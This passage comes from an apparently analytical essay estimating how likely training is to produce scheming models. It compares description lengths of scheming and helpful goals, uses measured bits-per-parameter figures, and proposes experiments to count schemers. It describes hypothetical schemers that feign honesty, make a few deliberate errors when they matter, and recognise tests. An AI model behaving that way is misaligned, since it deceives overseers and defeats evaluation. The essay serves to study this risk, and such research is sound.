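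The claim that the Solomonoff prior is malign often appears alongside a similar claim about neural networks. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, and that this is a problem for alignment because it makes networks generalize in ways we don't endorse. Xu describes this as roughly the same argument as the one about the Solomonoff prior. The conclusions are similar, but most of the objections to the original argument don't apply to networks. A schemer doesn't have to guess an output rule, because its outputs are its own actions, and it doesn't have to compute the Solomonoff prior to understand that engineers are training it. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts that the Solomonoff prior is malign has learned almost nothing about how often gradient descent produces schemers.

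A bound on total loss doesn't rule out models with their own aims either. In the discussion of time-limited induction under Wyeth's post, a critic pointed out that an efficient learning algorithm with its own goals could stay within the bound by making only a few deliberate errors, when they matter.

For imitation learners, the distinction changes which models we should worry about. The general form of Cohen and colleagues' learner may consider any computable model of the demonstrator, so models containing simulated civilizations could in principle outweigh the true model. If the critic is right that these civilizations can't find their output channel, models containing them have much less weight than Christiano supposed, and the learner needs to compare fewer models. If engineers instead build the learner from a few trained networks, none of those networks contains a simulated civilization,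 and the main danger is that all of them are schemers.

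## How much a goal's description length matters beside the world model

A schemer and a helpful model of equal ability would have almost everything in common, including their knowledge of people, physics and the training process. The simplicity argument rests on the small part that differs, the goal. The goal may be such a small part of the model that its simplicity hardly matters, or its simplicity may decide which model training produces, because everything else is the same.

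### Goals as pointers

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to store a concept such as honesty. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to store at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so a schemer that did not need to store one of them would save at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

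A schemer needs the concept of honesty, because it has to represent what its overseers mean by honesty in order to seem honest. The goal itself may then be only a *pointer*, a short instruction to pursue whatever the model has stored in a particular place. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes a network that begins with a crude detector for gold coins and pursues whatever sets it off. Once the network's general knowledge includes a better account of gold coins, gradient descent replaces the detector with a pointer to that account.

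If a goal can point to a concept already in the world model, specifying the goal takes only as many bits as that concept's address. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts. If the training goal is number 12,634 and some suitable long-term goal is among the first 100, the training goal's address takes about 14 bits and the other about 7. But he sees no clear reason why simpler concepts should have shorter addresses. *Wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, is a more complicated concept than pleasure, but a model that has learned both may find it just as easy to pursue either. Concepts that matter in training may also get shorter addresses, which would favor the intended goal as well as a schemer's.

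To get an upper limit, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so a helpful goal with an address of average length takes at most 50 bits more to specify than the simplest scheming goal. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Hubinger expects the pointer to the intended goal to be harder to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a short pointer to its mother, but it will follow a person instead if it sees the person first. Similarly, a model meant to follow a certain person's instructions has to distinguish that person from anyone else who sits in their chair. Each distinction that affects training performance adds bits to the helpful goal's description, while a schemer can work out the distinction when it runs. This matters less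 when the training goal is simple. Carlsmith cites work by Hubinger and others that treats minimizing next-word prediction error as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

### Measured sizes

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store by training small language models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can beat guessing only by memorizing. If its log loss on a string is 400 bits lower than guessing would give, it has stored 400 bits about the string. The total stored rose as they added data and leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

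Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work that found 2 bits per parameter when a network saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range in the literature as 2 to 4. A seven-billion-parameter model can therefore store roughly 5 to 30 billion bits.

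Two experiments measured something close to the length of a pointer to a goal. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using a language model, without counting the model's weights toward the program's length. Their programs contained compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights. A program of 4,358 bits raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from less than 30 percent to 72.2 percent. The best scores on following instructions required slightly more than ten million bits. These figures are for models trained only to predict text. For models that their developers had trained further, using programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

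In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept a seven-billion-parameter model fixed except for 13 adjustable numbers, which together take 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on these numbers raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 percent on problems similar to those it trained on. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83 percent. The proposed explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant, while a worked solution also contains many irrelevant details that the model has to absorb.

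| What the bits specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| One of 2^50 concepts | 50 |
| The 13-parameter update | 208 |
| A program that improves mathematics | 4,358 |
| A program for the best instruction following, before further training | over 10 million |
| The concept of honesty itself, at 3.6 bits per parameter | up to 3.6 million |

The measured values are upper limits and include bits for skills and formatting. Most importantly, a schemer would score as well as a helpful model on these tests, so the shortest program that achieves a high score could produce either.

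### When only the difference counts

Let W be the number of bits that describe everything the two models share, and let g_H and g_S be the extra bits for a helpful goal and a scheming one. Under an exact program prior, the odds of scheming are

2^(−(W + g_S)) / 2^(−(W + g_H)) = 2^(g_H − g_S)

The length of the world model, W, cancels out of the odds between two goals that share that model. Suppose W is 10 billion bits, which a network of about 2.8 billion parameters could store at 3.6 bits each, and the pointers take 40 bits for the helpful goal and 30 for the scheming one. The odds are then 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1, in favor of scheming, and they would be the same if W were a thousand bits or a quadrillion.

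So Carlsmith's comparison with the size of the whole model doesn't weaken this version of the argument, because his upper limit of 50 bits would still give odds of about a quadrillion to one. The comparison does weaken the case for the mechanism he finds most convincing, in which a simpler goal frees parameters that training can use to earn more reward. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 50 bits take up about 14 parameters, and freeing those would hardly affect the reward of a model with billions.

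### When the prior follows complexity only loosely

For a network prior, description length may predict probability only roughly. We can write this as

−log2 P = a × (W + g) + e

where a is the average cost in probability of each bit of description, and e is the amount by which a particular network deviates from that average. The log2 of the odds of scheming is then

a × (g_H − g_S) + (e_H − e_S)

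An exact program prior has a = 1 and no deviations. Another prior could have the same a, W and pointers, but deviations that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 bits, one millionth of the total. If the deviations are independent for the two models, their difference has a standard deviation of about 14,000 bits, and the ten-bit advantage raises the chance that the prior favors scheming only from 50 percent to 50.03 percent. The prior would still favor one model enormously, typically by thousands of bits, but knowing the lengths of the goals would give us almost no help in predicting which one. The ten-bit advantage would stand out only if the deviations stayed below about one part in a billion.

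Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the two networks store the same knowledge in the same way, whatever makes that knowledge unusually likely or unlikely affects both equally and cancels along with W, leaving only the deviations in the parts that differ. The total deviation therefore matters less than how much of it the two networks share. If the remaining deviations were 10 percent of each pointer's length, or 4 and 3 bits, their difference would have a standard deviation of 5 bits, and the shorter goal would be favored about 98 percent of the time.

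Even a small object's probability can differ greatly from what its description length predicts. For example, random networks almost never computed whether two digits were equal, although that function has a short description. Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that a measured bias towards simple functions extends to goals. Such a bias may help a network predict because many real patterns are simple, but there is no true goal in the world for the network to discover.

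### How many goals would fit

So far each class has contained a single goal. If N_S scheming goals and N_H helpful goals would all fit the training data, and the goals within each class have equal length, the exact prior gives

log2 of the odds of scheming = (g_H − g_S) + log2(N_S / N_H)

With 1,024 scheming goals of 30 bits and one helpful goal of 40 bits, the length term and the count term are each 10 bits, and the odds in favor of scheming rise to about a million to one. If 1,024 helpful goals also fit, for example because many readings of "do what the user wants" lead to the same behavior in training, the count term is zero again.

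Having more scheming goals can raise the odds of scheming only up to a limit. Once the world model is fixed, a goal that takes g bits to specify has weight 2^(−g), and the weights of all possible goals add up to at most one because no goal's code is the beginning of another's. If the helpful goal takes 40 bits, the scheming goals together can outweigh it by at most 2^40 to 1. If it has a 12-bit address, the limit is about 4,000 to 1.

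This gives a scale for a question Hubinger left open, which is how many bits "underwater" alignment is, meaning by how much training favors deception. He thinks training several models might be enough if the number is 10, while 10,000 could require fundamentally different training methods. Under the exact prior, with everything except the goal shared, the number can reach 10,000 only if the helpful goal takes at least 10,000 bits to specify given a world model that already represents it.

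With a loose prior, the effect of the number of scheming goals depends on where the deviations arise. If they come mainly from the machinery of scheming, which all schemers share, then the 1,024 scheming goals have one deviation in common, and the 20-bit advantage raises the chance of scheming only to 50.06 percent. But if each goal has its own independent deviation of thousands of bits, the goal with the most favorable deviation gets nearly all the weight. Each of the 1,025 goals is almost equally likely to be that goal, so the chance of scheming is about 99.9 percent. This is the result of the strict counting argument, in which description length has almost no effect. An imprecise prior therefore weakens the argument from simplicity but doesn't necessarily make scheming less likely.

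### Whether the world model cancels

The cancellation can hold even when two trained networks contain different knowledge. If every possible world model can go with either goal, summing the prior weights over all world models gives both goals the same factor. But exchanging one goal for the other must leave the description length of everything else unchanged. If W is 10 billion bits, a change of one part in a billion is ten bits, the same as the difference between the pointers.

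One goal may require a concept that the other doesn't, which could add as many as 3.6 million bits to its description by Carlsmith's generous estimate. This seems unlikely to determine which goal is favored in a model trained on a large amount of text, because such a model has to learn about honesty, machine learning and human wishes whatever its goal. The shortest program for predicting the world might instead contain little more than the laws of physics and compute everything else as it ran. It would then have no stored concept of helpfulness to point to, so the helpful goal would need a much longer description, which would favor scheming. A network with limited running time can't rely as heavily on working things out from physics as it runs.

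The two models may also differ in their computation at run time. A schemer's extra reasoning adds nothing to the description of its weights if the planning ability that both models share can already do it. But if that reasoning needed 1,000 parameters of its own, at 3.6 bits each, the description would grow by 3,600 bits, and the schemer's ten-bit advantage would become a 3,590-bit disadvantage.

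The third possibility is that no separate part of the network contains the goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for such a part in a 32-billion-parameter model writing code for a list of subtasks. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represented the next subtask. Copying this output into the model while it wrote a program in another language usually made it carry out the same subtask there. This resembles a slot whose contents can change without changing the rest of the model.

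The slot is spread over many heads, though. When the experimenters cut off these 122 heads from the task description and the code, the model still did the subtask about as well as before, because other heads carried the same information. Its performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. If each of 122 heads had to store its own copy of a goal's pointer in its weights, a 10-bit difference in length between two goals' pointers would become 1,220 bits, favoring the goal with the shorter pointer. But in the experiment the heads repeatedly read the subtask from the prompt instead of storing it. When the researchers replaced what the heads read there, the model switched to the other subtask about 94 percent of the time.

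The experiment is therefore evidence of shared machinery for goals that a user supplies. A schemer's long-term goal would instead have to come from elsewhere, presumably the weights, and the experiment doesn't show how a network would store it. If the goal consists of many habits spread through the network, as Belrose and Pope expect, changing the goal also changes much of the rest of the network, and g_H − g_S no longer describes the whole difference.

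The table gives the effect of each assumption in the example, where a positive number favors scheming.

| Assumption | Effect on the log2 odds | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| The scheming goal has a pointer 10 bits shorter | +10 | Scheming |
| 1,024 scheming goals fit instead of one | +10 | Scheming |
| 1,024 helpful goals fit instead of one | −10 | Helpfulness |
| Scheming needs 1,000 extra parameters | −3,600 | Helpfulness |
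| Each class has its own deviation of one part in a million | About 14,000 either way | Neither |
| Each goal has its own deviation of that size | Odds approach N_S to N_H | The more numerous class |

### Measuring the difference in a real network

To apply the formulas, we would need to know the probability of each class of networks to within a few bits. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that a random draw from the initial distribution has a one in 10^360,000,000 chance, or about 1.2 billion bits, of landing near a trained language model with 31 million parameters and behaving almost identically. That is more than ten times what a network of this size could memorize at 3.6 bits per parameter, so estimating W from storage capacity may give a value far too low for a network prior.

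The errors in such estimates are far larger than ten bits. The simplest version of the method usually gives probabilities that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their improved version is. The result also depends on how similar the behavior has to be, and halving the permitted difference adds about 15 million bits. The method also measures the region around a single network, while the odds of scheming depend on all the networks in each class.

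Measuring a network's volume can detect some large differences between networks that behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to fail on certain held-out images. The second network had the smaller volume even when they measured it using only training images, on which the two networks gave indistinguishable results. They hope the method will eventually help to detect scheming.

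Subtracting two totals of a billion bits is a poor way to find a difference of ten. It would be better to start both models from the same pretrained network and measure only what changes:

1. Choose a small space of updates to that network, such as the 13 adjustable numbers in the mathematics experiment.
2. Draw many random updates and keep those that reach a given reward in training.
3. Test the resulting models in situations where a schemer would behave differently, and count the schemers and the helpful models.
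4. Take log2 of the ratio. This includes the lengths of the goals, the deviations and the number of goals, so nobody has to estimate them separately.

At odds of 1,000 to 1, several thousand successful draws would usually include a few of the rarer kind. Step 3 is the hard part because a capable schemer might recognize the test. Looking inside the network is not yet a reliable substitute for the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a goal's location could be read from a model's activations as the model moved through a grid, but that simple changes to those activations didn't reliably change where the model went.

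The count would also describe random updates, but gradient descent may favor different ones. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the share of starting weights from which training leads to a given behavior, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. For small updates, one could estimate this share by repeating the training from many random starts, then compare the results with the random draws.
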